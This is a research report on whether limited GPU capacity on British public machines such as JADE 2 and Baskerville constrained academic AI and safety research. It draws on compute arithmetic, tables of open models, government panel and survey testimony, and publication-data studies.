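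The gap has since grown much wider. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had compute equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s, the successor to the A100.

### What one group could train

An average JADE 2 user got about 6,000 GPU-hours a year. Training BERT-Large, the larger version of the model that Google released in 2018, from scratch would take about 5,900, so one person could have trained it once a year with almost nothing left for other work. Five users who pooled their allocations would have had 30,000 GPU-hours, enough to train one 1.3-billion-parameter model, which would take about 26,000. That run would last four and a half months on a single eight-GPU server.

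A group with A100s could train larger models. A Sulis project at the top of the typical range had 50,000 GPU-hours, enough to train a 6.7-billion-parameter model, which needed about 36,000. But one user could hold only 30 GPUs at once there, so the training would have taken seven weeks of continuous running on a machine meant for many small jobs.

For some research purposes, small models are a poor substitute for large ones because they behave differently. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* examined six tasks on which LaMDA, a family of Google models, scored close to random until training compute passed about 10^22 FLOP. Training a model of that size would take 110,000 GPU-hours on JADE 2, equal to the yearly shares of 18 average users. Among the more than 200 test tasks in the paper, those tagged "truthfulness", a central topic in safety research, were among the most likely to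 show this kind of jump. On all six LaMDA tasks, however, the probability that the model gave to the right answer was already improving in the small models while their scores stayed near random. A researcher with a small allocation could therefore have studied some of these abilities in weak form, but the paper found no simple way to tell from a small model which abilities would appear in larger ones.

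### Memory: running a large model

Once a company or consortium has paid for training, the academic only has to load the weights. Models of the period usually used two bytes per parameter, so 175 billion parameters take up 350 GB. The weights have to fit in GPU memory, because keeping them in a server's ordinary memory and passing them to the GPUs a piece at a time is very slow.

No single server in JADE 2 or Baskerville could hold 350 GB in GPU memory. A JADE 2 server had 256 GB, and a Baskerville server had 160 GB, or 320 GB in the few with 80 GB chips. Even GLM-130B, which needs 260 GB, was 4 GB too large for a JADE 2 server. Zeng and colleagues had chosen its size to fit on one server with eight 40 GB A100s.

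Two JADE 2 servers or three of Baskerville's ordinary servers could hold a 175-billion-parameter model. *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (2022), a study of how well language models grasp implied meaning, used sixteen 40 GB A100s for OPT-175B and eight for the 13- and 30-billion-parameter versions. A sixteen-GPU job was within Baskerville's later limit of 32 GPUs per job, but JADE 2's queue for eight-GPU jobs did not allow one that large unless the operators made an exception.

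Running the model takes little computing compared with training it. One forward pass costs two operations per parameter, or 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP per token for a model of GPT-3's size. Testing it on 10,000 prompts of 500 tokens each, 5 million tokens in all, would take about five A100 GPU-hours at 30% of peak. Generating text one token at a time uses the chips much less efficiently, but even at 3% of peak the experiment would take only 52 GPU-hours, or a bit over three hours on sixteen GPUs. A tiny allocation would cover it if all sixteen GPUs were free at the same time.

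Keeping a model loaded for colleagues to query at any time is more expensive. The BLOOM team served its model from sixteen GPUs on a commercial cloud. Running that many for a month uses 11,520 GPU-hours, which is nearly twice an average JADE 2 user's yearly share and would cost about £6,300 at Cambridge's price of £0.55 per GPU-hour.

Storing each parameter less precisely also saves memory. By October 2022, according to Zeng and colleagues, researchers could run OPT-175B and BLOOM at one byte per parameter on eight RTX 3090s, consumer graphics cards with 24 GB of memory each. At that precision, BLOOM takes up 176 GB and fits in one JADE 2 server. GLM-130B ran at half a byte per parameter on four RTX 3090s, with almost no loss of quality. A department could buy such hardware without applying to a national panel, so the shortage of big public machines mattered much less for running the largest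 open models by the end of 2022 than it had that spring. However, interpretability researchers need extra memory to read a model's internal values while it runs, and lower precision changes those values.

### Memory: fine-tuning

In the usual set-up for fine-tuning, which Meta and Zeng and colleagues both used in some form, the program keeps several numbers for every parameter:

- a working copy, at 2 bytes
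- the latest error signal for that parameter, at 2 bytes
- a more precise master copy, at 4 bytes
- two running averages of past error signals, at 4 bytes each

That makes 16 bytes per parameter, or 2,800 GB for a model of GPT-3's size, before counting any intermediate results. Holding that much would take eleven JADE 2 servers or eighteen of Baskerville's ordinary ones. Baskerville limited each job to 32 GPUs, which would not have provided enough memory even with the 80 GB chips. Among the public machines whose limits are still on record, only Wilkes3, where one user could hold 64 GPUs, might have had enough memory, and only if the chips had 80 GB each.

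The amount of computation can be trivial. Fine-tuning a 175-billion-parameter model on 5 million tokens takes 5 × 10^18 FLOP, or about 16 A100 GPU-hours. Researchers still could not have run this experiment on a national machine that offered plenty of GPU-hours but only eight GPUs at a time.

Broader fine-tuning takes more compute. The BLOOM team fine-tuned its model to follow instructions on a wide mix of tasks, using 13 billion tokens, and found that performance levelled off after 1 to 6 billion. By the formula, training on 1 billion tokens takes about 3,000 A100 GPU-hours, a modest project on Sulis, and training on 13 billion takes about 41,000, a large one. However, Sulis did not let one user hold enough GPUs to fit the model.

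Researchers could freeze the original weights and train a small number of added ones, which took little more memory than running the model. But this limits what an experiment can test, since a safety researcher may want to know what full retraining does to a model, for example whether it removes an unwanted behaviour or only hides it.

### Which models a British lab could download, and when

The memory calculations matter only for models whose weights were available. The table lists the main open releases of the period, with the memory needed to run each model at two bytes per parameter and to fully fine-tune it at sixteen bytes per parameter.

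| Model | Weights available | Parameters | To run | To fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large (Google) | 2018 | 355 million | 0.7 GB | 6 GB |
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | 2019 | 1.5 billion | 3 GB | 24 GB |
| T5-11B (Google) | 2019 | 11 billion | 22 GB | 176 GB |
| GPT-J (EleutherAI) | 2021 | 6 billion | 12 GB | 96 GB |
| GPT-NeoX-20B (EleutherAI) | early 2022 | 20 billion | 40 GB | 320 GB |
| OPT-66B (Meta) | 2022 | 66 billion | 132 GB | 1,056 GB |
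| OPT-175B (Meta) | 2022, on request | 175 billion | 350 GB | 2,800 GB |
| BLOOM | 2022 | 176 billion | 352 GB | 2,820 GB |
| GLM-130B | 2022 | 130 billion | 260 GB | 2,080 GB |

BERT ran on almost any GPU, and researchers could freely examine its internals. But it was built to fill in missing words and classify text, and could not write at length, so it was unsuitable for studying how a model misleads a reader or follows harmful instructions. GPT-2 could write longer text, and one GPU on JADE 2 was enough to fine-tune it, but fine-tuning it on the first JADE's 16 GB GPUs required a memory-saving technique.

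T5-11B was the largest of the early releases, and a JADE 2 server could just about fine-tune it. Google designed it to turn one text into another, as in translation or summarising, which made it an awkward substitute for GPT-3. GPT-J was much closer to GPT-3 in design. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, released it about a year after OpenAI published GPT-3, and a single JADE 2 server could fine-tune it. GPT-J was probably the most useful release before 2022 for an ordinary British group doing safety work on text generators.

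GPT-NeoX-20B was new in that EleutherAI published copies of the model saved throughout training as well as the final weights. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) links to these copies, which let researchers study how a behaviour developed without paying for the training run. EleutherAI trained the model on twelve servers of eight A100s, according to *ChatGPT Alternative Solutions* (2024), a survey of language models. That is 96 GPUs, fewer than half of Baskerville's, so British public machines were physically large enough for a project of this kind. However, EleutherAI had a cloud company, CoreWeave, to provide its GPUs, and British groups did not.

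The range of available model sizes also grew in 2022. Meta's OPT came in many sizes, and the BLOOM team trained six models, from 560 million to 176 billion parameters, on the same collection of text. Researchers could use sets like these to study how a fault changes with scale without training the models themselves. OPT-175B and BLOOM gave outsiders models as large as GPT-3 whose internals they could examine, about two years after OpenAI had described GPT-3.

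Between mid-2020 and early 2022, the largest text models that British academics could download had at most about 13 billion parameters, roughly a thirteenth as many as GPT-3. Google's multilingual version of T5 reached that size in late 2020. Extra GPUs would have helped academics run and fine-tune these smaller models, but matching GPT-3's size would have required a very large training run. Outsiders could use GPT-3 only through OpenAI's API.

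### What the arithmetic leaves out

Each training calculation above covers one successful run, but real projects include many that fail. The BLOOM team estimated that its final run produced about 37% of the project's computing emissions, with the rest coming from trial runs, evaluation and other work. If compute followed emissions, the whole project used about 2.7 times as much as the final run and would have occupied Baskerville for 19 months instead of seven. Meta estimated that the total for OPT was about twice that of the final run. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* cites one project in which exploration used about as much compute as the final run, and notes that nobody can check such claims.

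JADE 2 consisted entirely of V100s, chips on which training large models could fail. The BLOOM team first tried to train a 104-billion-parameter model on V100s, but training broke down beyond recovery. The team suspected the number format. V100s work fastest with a 16-bit format that covers only a narrow range of values, which large models can exceed. A100s support an alternative with a much wider range, and switching to it solved the problem. OpenAI did train GPT-3 on V100s, so the problem could be overcome, but Zeng and colleagues needed months of investigation and more than 30 failed trials at this scale to make the narrow format work, even on A100s.

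Hardware failures also interrupted training. Meta restarted OPT-175B by hand at least 35 times in two months and removed more than 100 faulty servers, and *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) counts over 40 interruptions in two weeks of Meta's records. The BLOOM team lost one or two GPUs a week on average, but it had spare servers and saved its progress every three hours. A British project that used an entire machine would have had no spares.

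Staff have to deal with all this, often at night. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a workshop about GPT-3, says one participant compared this kind of work to particle accelerator experiments, which need many people with different skills. The GLM-130B paper has 18 authors. Even with a free machine, a British group would have had to find engineers, whom companies paid much better than universities did.

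Preparing training data also took work. OpenAI started with 45 TB of compressed web text and filtered it down to 570 GB. By comparison, a project on the Baskerville machine gets 1 TB of storage by default and has to justify any more, according to the University of Birmingham's *Baskerville System*. Data became less of an obstacle during the period as EleutherAI and others published ready-made collections that anyone could train on.

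Training a GPT-3-sized model on JADE 2 would have taken about 3.5 million GPU-hours, more than the 3 million that all its academic users together used in a year. To approve it, the operators would have had to turn away some 500 people for more than nine months, along with the Hartree Centre's paying customers. An allocation panel would probably have been right to refuse. The largest awards in EPSRC's guides were for 200,000 GPU-hours on Wilkes2, which had older chips. British researchers sometimes got far more abroad. The government's panel described a team from Imperial College London and DeepMind that won 850,000 GPU-hours on JUWELS Booster, a German supercomputer, for neural networks in quantum chemistry. That is nearly 80% of the GPU-hours used in BLOOM's final training run and would have filled Baskerville for almost six months.

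### Safety experiments by the hardware they needed

The table below sorts typical safety experiments by the least hardware that could run them at the end of 2022. "Server" means a JADE 2 server with eight 32 GB V100s. Experiments that depend on models released after 2020 could not have been run in 2020 on any hardware.

| Hardware | Experiment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No GPU | Proving a theorem about an agent's incentives | Needs only the researcher's time |
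| No GPU | Testing GPT-3's answers through the API | OpenAI supplied the GPUs |
| One GPU | Training an agent in a toy world with a flawed scoring rule | Small networks, short runs |
| One GPU | Reading and editing the internals of BERT, GPT-2 or GPT-J | 12 GB at most for the weights |
| One GPU | Giving GPT-2 a bad habit by fine-tuning, then trying to remove it | 24 GB |
| One server | Doing the same with GPT-J | 96 GB |
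| One server | Reading the internals of GPT-NeoX-20B or OPT-66B | 40 GB or 132 GB for the weights |
| One server | Training BERT-Large from scratch on altered data | About a month per run |
| One server | Testing BLOOM's behaviour at one byte per parameter | 176 GB |
| Two servers | Testing BLOOM or OPT-175B at two bytes per parameter | About 350 GB; over the usual JADE 2 job limit |
| Eleven servers | Fully fine-tuning BLOOM or OPT-175B | About 2,800 GB; far over the usual JADE 2 job limit |
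| Whole machine | Training a 13-billion-parameter model twice, with and without harmful text in the data | Six weeks on JADE 2 |
| Whole machine | Training one model of GPT-3's size | About 290 days on JADE 2, if nothing failed |
| Impossible | Training a model of GPT-3's size twice to compare two methods | 19 months on JADE 2, before any failures |
| Impossible | Training a model of PaLM's size | More than six years on JADE 2 |
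| Impossible | Reading the internals of GPT-3 or PaLM | The companies kept the weights secret, so more GPUs would not have helped |

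## Surveys and testimony: what researchers said they could not do

No British academic could have fully fine-tuned a model of GPT-3's size on JADE 2, but this held back research only if someone wanted to do it. The government and its advisers asked researchers about compute in 2022, and a House of Lords committee asked them about language models in 2023. Most respondents worked on AI in general or used it in another science, and very little of what they said was about safety.

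### The Turing Institute and Technopolis survey

The Alan Turing Institute and Technopolis, a consultancy, surveyed British researchers for UKRI in the spring of 2022. In the Software Sustainability Institute's *Survey* (2022), a notice published on 16 March, Technopolis invited answers from every user of Britain's digital research infrastructure, which covers computers, data stores, software and the staff who run them. Organisations that did not yet use AI could also take part. The survey took 15 to 20 minutes and closed on 8 April. CEDA's *Your current and future needs for AI* (2022) carried the same invitation to environmental scientists.

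Half of the respondents in Technopolis Group's *Review of Digital Research Infrastructure for AI* said that the compute provision did not match their requirements, according to *So you want to build a world leading AI leading economy*, a summary by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin. The summary doesn't give the number of respondents. The review's final report was published on 6 April 2023.

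Most respondents typically relied on a computer belonging to their group, laboratory or university, which was convenient but underpowered. Around half also used a commercial cloud, but this is a poor measure of shortage because interviewees said they liked the cloud for other reasons. It let them avoid writing long proposals, and it suited prototypes and sudden peaks in demand. These findings do not show whether anybody dropped a project or changed subject.

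According to slides on its computing history published by JADE (2024), the Turing Institute started on Microsoft's cloud. Once its research teams were in place, it found that the cloud did not provide GPUs at good enough value for the scale they needed. It turned to JADE and helped to upgrade that machine from P100s to V100s in about 2019, though JADE's user guides do not give this date. Microsoft's cloud remained the institute's default.

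GPUs were the respondents' highest priority for current and future needs. People came next, with 62% wanting many more research software engineers, who write and maintain code for scientists, and 61% wanting training for researchers. Gilbert + Tobin also reports that 37% rated their own skills in organising data or code as poor or very poor. Combining data from several sources was a significant or moderate barrier for 45%.

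Most researchers surveyed expected their demand for computing capacity to double within five years. The largest training runs were on course to grow about a thousandfold in that time, so these researchers were not planning to keep up with OpenAI. Perhaps most never wanted to, since a good model for spotting tumours need not be enormous. They may also have limited their plans to what they thought a British university could ever provide, in which case scarcity lowered their forecasts. The survey responses can't distinguish between these two explanations.

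This survey and the government's compute review are not independent sources, because the government's panel cited the Turing and Technopolis work, which it dated to 2022, when it said that regional machines with GPUs were full or under-resourced.

### Projects described to the government's panel

The UK government's panel also collected accounts from particular teams, including one from Imperial College London and DeepMind that won 850,000 GPU-hours on the German machine JUWELS Booster. The team used neural networks to approximate solutions to the Schrödinger equation for many particles, which chemists need to predict how molecules behave. According to the panel, the project would have been impossible in Britain because the training needed more compute than public facilities could offer, industrial partners could not open their internal machines to it, and commercial clouds were too expensive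 and lacked fast enough connections between GPUs.

Baskerville could have done the work by running nothing else for about six months, so "impossible" seems too strong if it refers to the hardware. But no British allocation panel was likely to approve that. The project was out of reach because many people had to share a few machines. A different allocation policy could have eased this kind of scarcity for one team by leaving less for everyone else. Having DeepMind, a Google company, on the team did not solve the problem.

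Researchers at University College London and King's College London had a similar experience with models trained on brain scans to help doctors find signs of disease. They needed a large cluster of high-memory GPUs on a fast network, and a small prototype could not demonstrate the value of the approach. Public machines could not support the work, so the researchers bought local clusters with dozens of GPUs and used NVIDIA's Cambridge-1 for free. A safety group with an equally large experiment could also have tried to buy hardware, but it would have had trouble getting access to Cambridge-1.

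Both teams did the research they wanted to do, but the shortage took up time and money and reduced their control over where they worked. The panel published no case study of an AI team that gave up, and it would have struggled to find one because facilities did not routinely collect data on unsuccessful bids.

Foreign machines were an alternative for some researchers. One told the panel that European resources had provided six times as many GPU-hours as were available to them in Britain. Since 2010, British researchers had taken part in 20% of the projects under PRACE, a European scheme for sharing supercomputers, and 5% of those under INCITE, its American counterpart. These shares cover every science, so they are weak evidence about machine learning. The sixfold figure comes from one researcher whose bid succeeded, and nobody reported how many British applicants had failed.

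The evidence that researchers left is much weaker. The panel called its evidence on AI researchers "anecdotal", and used the same word for the risk that highly skilled people would move to countries with better machines. It was more definite about research software engineers, who it found were leaving academia because of low salaries, short-term contracts, lack of recognition and uncertain careers. More computing power would not solve these problems, and AI researchers with offers from companies presumably had some of the same reasons to leave.

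### How the panel connected compute to safety

The panel said that academics who depended on outside partners for compute suffered "a loss of research independence", and its remark about oversight and safety followed from this. It had the same worry about research that is harder to commercialise, but didn't explain how dependence would affect either kind of work. Presumably a company that supplies the GPUs can refuse them to a project that might embarrass it, or an academic who expects a refusal doesn't propose the project. Neither of the two teams above reported either problem, but they worked on quantum chemistry and brain imaging, which are unlikely to embarrass a technology company.

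In a separate passage, closer to an actual safety experiment, the UK government's panel wrote that AI researchers need to examine training data to understand how it influences a model's behaviour. GPUs alone would not have been enough for this, because companies could keep that data private.

Elsewhere, the review mostly treats safety as a reason to allocate compute carefully. The panel suggested that the government consider how compute-intensive research is overseen for ethics and safety, and support research into ways of monitoring what large machines are used for. These suggestions concern what academics might build with more GPUs, rather than the worry that too few GPUs kept them from checking what companies had built.

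### Building a large model

The plainest testimony about large models came from institutions that wanted to build one. The Alan Turing Institute had drawn up plans for a "Turing Foundation Model", a large language model that British public-sector researchers would develop with government and industry. According to the panel, the institute argued that the necessary compute put such technology out of British researchers' reach and left it to a handful of large, mostly foreign companies. The project would also have trained hundreds of doctoral students. The arithmetic supports the institute's claim that the compute was out of reach, but its view of the remedy is less impartial because it would have led the project.

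The AI Council, a committee of experts that advised the government, similarly warned in *The UK Large Language Models Opportunity* (2022) that without national capability the government risked "handing the keys" of an important technology to overseas companies. In a memo on the same subject, the council wrote that academics lacked the technology giants' compute and that British start-ups lacked the long-term capital available in America. It also argued that language models differ from other AI methods in needing money and expertise concentrated in one place. If that is right, spreading the same number of GPUs evenly over forty universities would not help anyone train a large model. The council's main concern was sovereignty, or whether Britain could rely on technology it did not control, which is separate from an academic interest in how models fail.

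In 2023 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee held an inquiry into large language models. The Alan Turing Institute (2023) submitted one response combining the views of its researchers with expertise in the field. *Oxford Internet Institute, University of Oxford—written evidence (LLM0074)*, from six Oxford researchers including Bean and Kirk, cited their research on both the governance and the technical side of language models. The compute shortage had not driven these academics out of the field, even though British universities could not afford the largest models. Studying a language model, however, costs much less than building one.

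### Controlled access or more GPUs

In *Future of Compute Review*, GovAI's August 2022 submission to the panel, Heim and Anderljung (2022), who were among the people most concerned about safety, asked whether academics would be better off with money than with compute. A researcher given money could spend it on staff, data or GPUs, and would probably choose better than a central planner.

They also gave reasons to provide compute directly rather than give researchers money to buy it. University purchasing rules might make it hard to buy enough, and a national body could negotiate lower prices or run its own machines more cheaply. Many academics might also be more interested in theoretical questions than in building the most powerful systems, and would presumably spend the money on something else. This possibility complicates the claim that scarcity pushed academics toward theory, especially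 as it was raised by two authors who wanted more academic work on large models.

Heim and Anderljung worried mainly that the compute divide would leave fewer outside experts able to examine the largest and most influential models. They named robustness, fairness and interpretability as the research at stake. The divide affected the use of models as well as their training. They pointed out that a single server able to hold BLOOM had cost over $199,000 at its launch.

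To limit misuse, Heim and Anderljung proposed structured access, for example through an API, which lets the provider see when somebody is generating political text in bulk and block dangerous requests. As an example of misuse, they cited scientists who had set a drug-discovery system to look for toxic molecules instead of harmless ones and found new candidates predicted to be more poisonous than known chemical weapons. If Britain set up a national compute fund, Heim and Anderljung wanted it to host models from companies, universities and government departments behind its own API, so that outside researchers could test systems such as one that picks out people suspected of tax fraud.

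Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues (2022), a group from Cambridge, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the AI company Anthropic, put more weight on hardware. In *Future of compute review*, they asked the panel to explore ways to increase academic compute, especially for researchers working on beneficial applications and on AI safety and security. They expected this to improve scrutiny of commercial research, and they wrote that there was evidence of substantial latent demand among academics. They listed API access to trained models as an additional measure. Of the testimony to the panel described here, theirs is the most direct statement that safety researchers needed more compute.

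Access to shared models has advantages over GPUs. It is cheap, since hundreds of people can query the same copy of a model. More importantly, it was the only way to study models whose weights the companies kept secret.

An ordinary API is no use for interpretability research or experiments on training, though. It also lets the company decide who may test its product and on what terms. A government-run API of the kind Heim and Anderljung proposed would reduce that problem, but only if companies handed over their models, and Heim and Anderljung's submission offered no way to make them do so.

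Whether access or hardware matters more depends mostly on the experiment. Researchers need access to test how the most capable existing model behaves, and hardware to retrain a model whose weights are public. The release of OPT-175B and BLOOM in 2022 therefore strengthened the case for hardware.

The UK government's panel took something from both camps. It recommended a new national AI machine, and wrote that public systems should be able to host large models for many users and should offer companies a platform for sharing private models securely with selected researchers. In *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, the safety specialists Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues, now joined by Heim, Anderljung and an OpenAI employee, said that the review lacked adequate strategies for responsible use of compute, and asked again for academic access to large pre-trained models.

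They also wanted tiered access, an idea from the earlier submissions. In the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's version, users who wanted larger amounts of compute on the new machine would have to show that they would use it responsibly or open their systems to external review. The rule makes sense for someone training a powerful new model, but it would also have meant more paperwork for a safety group running a large fine-tuning experiment than for one running a small experiment. This would have mildly encouraged academics to work on small models, although the rule's supporters wanted them to study large ones.

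### Talent or compute

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, surveyed AI researchers in the United States and published the results in 2023 as *The Main Resource is the Human*. Respondents put talent ahead of compute as a constraint on their work.

British testimony is split on whether skills or hardware was the bigger barrier. Users told the UK government's panel about a lack of skills more often than any other barrier, which agrees with CSET. But the panel heard from businesses and every branch of science, and a small engineering firm new to supercomputers may struggle just to find out that public machines exist. Respondents to the Turing and Technopolis survey, who were closer to AI, put GPUs first and engineers second. Part of the difference may come from the survey's subject, since people who agree to spend twenty minutes on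 a questionnaire about infrastructure are likely to say they need more of it.

CSET's result weakens the general claim that compute was what held academic AI back, but it doesn't apply neatly to British safety research. American researchers had different machines and budgets, and a ranking by AI researchers as a whole is weak evidence about the few who wanted to work on the largest models. Those few could have been short of GPUs even if the field overall was short of people. The two shortages also overlap. A group without an engineer who can split a model across 64 GPUs can't make use of that many, so its leader may well report a lack of talent even if a lack of compute would have stopped the project next.

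Some researchers avoided large shared machines even when they could have used them. SHAREing's *Discussion with AI community on barrier to adopting large shared resources* suggests that they like jobs to start at once and fail quickly, so they can fix errors and try again. That would explain why respondents to the Turing and Technopolis survey stayed with underpowered local machines. SHAREing describes these reasons as outsiders' assumptions, however, and planned to check them by talking to AI researchers.

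### Who answered, and who was missing

Everyone who gave evidence knew that it might influence public spending. Academics who say they need more GPUs are probably telling the truth, but they have no reason to understate the need. This incentive can have a large effect on who answers an open survey. If only 30% of eligible researchers were short of compute, but they were a bit more than twice as likely as their colleagues to respond, they would have made up half of the respondents, which is the share that Gilbert + Tobin reports. Nothing shows that this happened, but the 50% is compatible with quite a wide range of true figures.

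All five members of the panel belonged to organisations that would benefit from more spending on compute. Three worked for Google, the consultancy Accenture and the trade association techUK. The other two were senior figures at Edinburgh, which hosts ARCHER2 and Tursa, and Oxford, which owned both JADE machines. Google sells cloud computing, and the panel recommended that government consider commercial cloud as a quick way to meet demand. But it also concluded that the cloud could not replace public machines, so it is hard to see a consistent bias toward any one employer.

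Company employees also signed two of the documents that asked for more academic access to models. Anthropic and OpenAI had some reason to prefer APIs, which let a company appear open while keeping its weights private. But they had an equally obvious reason to avoid outside critics, and their employees were asking for more of them, so the signatures are weak evidence either way.

Surveys largely missed the people who could say most about whether scarcity changed careers. An invitation to users of British infrastructure would not usually reach a former lecturer who had moved to California in 2019, or a doctoral student who had joined DeepMind, and nobody seems to have asked such people systematically. If many of them left for lack of GPUs, a survey of those who stayed understates the problem, because the remaining researchers are disproportionately those whose work never needed many GPUs. Counting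 departures would exaggerate the problem if most people left for the salary.

Later surveys will not fill that gap. techUK's *Call for input* publicised a newer study of British demand for AI compute up to 2035, for which Technopolis and London Economics asked each organisation or research group for a single answer. Technopolis' *UK High-Performance Computing for AI* asks respondents for a consolidated view where possible. This stops one large laboratory from answering many times, but it also means that a professor answers for the students, including any who thought of an experiment on a large model, worked out what it would need and never mentioned it.

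## Publication data: where academic research moved as compute grew

Publication records list authors and their employers, so they include people whom surveys of British academics missed, such as those who had left for companies. Researchers have used these records to work out who trained the largest models, which topics academics wrote about, and how both changed as compute grew. Most of this work covers the whole world and has little on Britain.

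### Who trained the largest models

Besiroglu and colleagues used a public dataset of about 650 notable machine learning models that lists each model's makers and estimated training compute. They counted a model as notable if it improved on the best previous results, had historical importance, or its paper was in the most cited tenth of machine learning papers from its period. They left out models that qualified only through wide use, because companies can reach a mass audience more easily. Among the quarter of models that used the most compute for their time, academic labs made about 65% in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Teams with only industry authors made about 81% of these models in 2022.

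The cutoff for the top quarter rises as models grow. If a university lab's largest model grew tenfold in five years while company models grew a thousandfold, the lab would drop out of the top quarter despite training bigger models than ever. The fall from 65% to 10% is good evidence that academics lost their place at the largest scale, but it doesn't show that any of them changed subject.

The same team counted 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022. Industry labs working alone made 16 of them, and academic institutions working alone made one. A lack of hardware may not explain this gap, because a billion parameters was not much by 2022, and five average JADE 2 users could have pooled enough time to train a model of about that size. Perhaps few academics saw the point, since they could download a better model instead of training a worse one. The team would also probably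 not have considered a small university copy notable enough to count.

Besiroglu and colleagues also compared the hardware reported in 2,333 papers from the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. On average, teams with industry authors had about five times the peak computing speed of teams without. Around 30% of the industry teams had better hardware than the best academic set-ups. The paper describes its methods only for a smaller exercise, a random sample of 519 papers in which the team could infer training compute for 109 models, so it is hard to check how they made the larger comparison.

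Hardware figures in papers are also patchy. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined papers on foundation models (large general-purpose models such as GPT-3) from eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024. Only about one in six gave the number of GPUs. The study also asked first authors how many GPUs they had used. In 46% of the 140 papers with both figures, the author had used more than the paper indicated, often for experiments left out of the final version.

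Among the papers that Hao and colleagues could measure, the median number of GPUs was four, half of one JADE 2 server. The mean was 46, because a few projects used very large numbers. Hao and colleagues found no strong link between the amount of compute and whether a team was academic or industrial, although companies dominated the top end when compute was measured by speed instead of number of chips. A typical published paper on large models therefore needed no more GPUs at once than JADE 2 allowed. This is weak evidence that researchers had enough compute, because the people who wrote those papers had already chosen projects they could finish.

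### Words as a measure of compute

Besiroglu and colleagues used OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research papers, to study how academics' topics changed between 2012 and 2021. Across about 1.2 million publications in the 25 largest subfields of machine learning, they compared how often abstracts used words linked to heavy computing and what share of papers had only academic authors. A 10% rise in the use of these words was associated with a 1.73% fall in the academic-only share. The fall was larger in natural language processing, the study of text and speech (2.43%), in machine translation (2.18%) and in language modelling (2.76%).

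If these changes are proportional, they are modest. In a subfield where 80% of papers had only academic authors, a doubling of compute words would, at the average rate, reduce that share to about 70%. Compute words actually rose over the decade by an average of 17.8% in academic abstracts and 33% in industry ones, so the associated decline is only a few per cent, while the academic share of the largest models collapsed. Academics seem mostly to have stayed in the compute-heavy subfields and worked at a smaller scale.

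The word list identifies compute-intensive topics only roughly. Besiroglu and colleagues drew it from the abstracts of papers whose models had used at least 10^19 FLOP, picking the common words that they expected to go with large-scale computing. "GPU" and "parallelism" are on it, but so are "size", "memory", "days", "expensive" and "costs", which an academic might also use when writing about shrinking a model to fit on a phone. The list also includes "GPT" and "Megatron", the names of company models, so a topic scores higher when its papers discuss company products, and such topics are likely to have more company authors. The general words probably hide part of the compute divide, and the model names exaggerate it. Besiroglu and colleagues report that the negative association survived reasonable changes to the list.

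Even a perfect list would not show whether growth in compute caused academics' share of papers to fall. Companies that want good translation software, for example, hire translation researchers and buy GPUs for them. Academics' share of translation papers would then fall as compute rose, even if every university had as many GPUs as it wanted.

The "academic-only" category is also misleading because it excludes papers written jointly with industry. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) counts 16,226 natural language processing papers with at least one industry author, of which only 1,574, about one in ten, had no author from outside industry. A British professor who writes a paper with a colleague at Google lowers the academic-only share, even though the professor has gained access to Google's machines and may be working on a larger model than before.

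Academics' use of released models gives better evidence that they adapted. Besiroglu and colleagues searched every NeurIPS paper from 2018 to 2022 for BERT and closely related models, and counted those that studied or modified one of these models instead of only comparing against it. The number more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, when it reached 65, or about 3% of the conference's papers. Some of the rise came from the growth of NeurIPS, and the count includes papers by company authors.

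The same thing later happened on a much larger scale. Hao and colleagues found that foundation models were the subject of 2% of accepted papers in 2022 and 35% in 2024. About three-quarters of the foundation-model papers had an academic senior author, and the most-used models were from Meta's open-weight LLaMA family. This growth is evidence against the idea that academics had never cared about large models. Some of it was surely fashion after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, but many academics evidently wanted to work on such models once they could download good ones.

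### Firms and universities at AI conferences

In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) looked for evidence of cause and effect. They collected 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019. Ten were AI conferences, and the other 47 covered subjects such as software engineering and mobile computing. They treated 2012 as the turning point, when a neural network trained on GPUs won the ImageNet image recognition contest by a surprisingly large margin. They argued that this worked as a natural experiment because nobody had planned for it.

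Ahmed and Wahed compared each AI conference with a weighted mixture of non-AI conferences that had followed the same path before 2012. They used the mixture to predict how many papers each group of authors would have published if deep learning (the use of large neural networks) had not taken off. The difference between the real and predicted numbers is the estimated effect, which the table gives in papers per AI conference per year. A simple before-and-after comparison would have mixed this effect with everything else that changed in computer science. In the second column, each paper's credit is split among its authors and their employers, so a joint paper no longer counts in full for everyone.

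| Group | Counting every paper in full | Splitting the credit |
|---|---|---|
| 46 large technology firms | +44.5 | +22.1 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40.2 | +18.3 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | +4.2 (not significant) | −6.1 |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | −0.1 (not significant) | −6.2 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14.3 | −11.9 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5.6 | −7.1 |

The rankings come from the QS World University Rankings for 2018. For scale, the technology firms published an average of 23 papers per conference per year over the whole dataset. The losses are measured against a predicted number of papers. Because AI conferences were growing fast, a university in the lower groups could have published more papers than before and still shown a loss.

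Ahmed and Wahed tested the method by treating software engineering conferences as if deep learning had transformed them, and then by treating the shock as if it had come in 2009. They found no effect in either test. These checks make it likely that something particular to AI happened around 2012, but they don't show that compute was the cause. Deep learning also raised the value of large private datasets and of the few people who knew how to make it work, and companies could outbid universities for both.

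To isolate the effect of compute, Ahmed and Wahed added OpenAI's estimates of the computing used by the best-known models of each year. In years when these models used more compute, firms published many more papers, the top 50 universities published slightly more, and universities ranked below 100 published fewer. But this measure has a single value for each year and rose steeply after 2012, so anything else that grew over the same years, such as AI salaries, would fit the publication data about as well.

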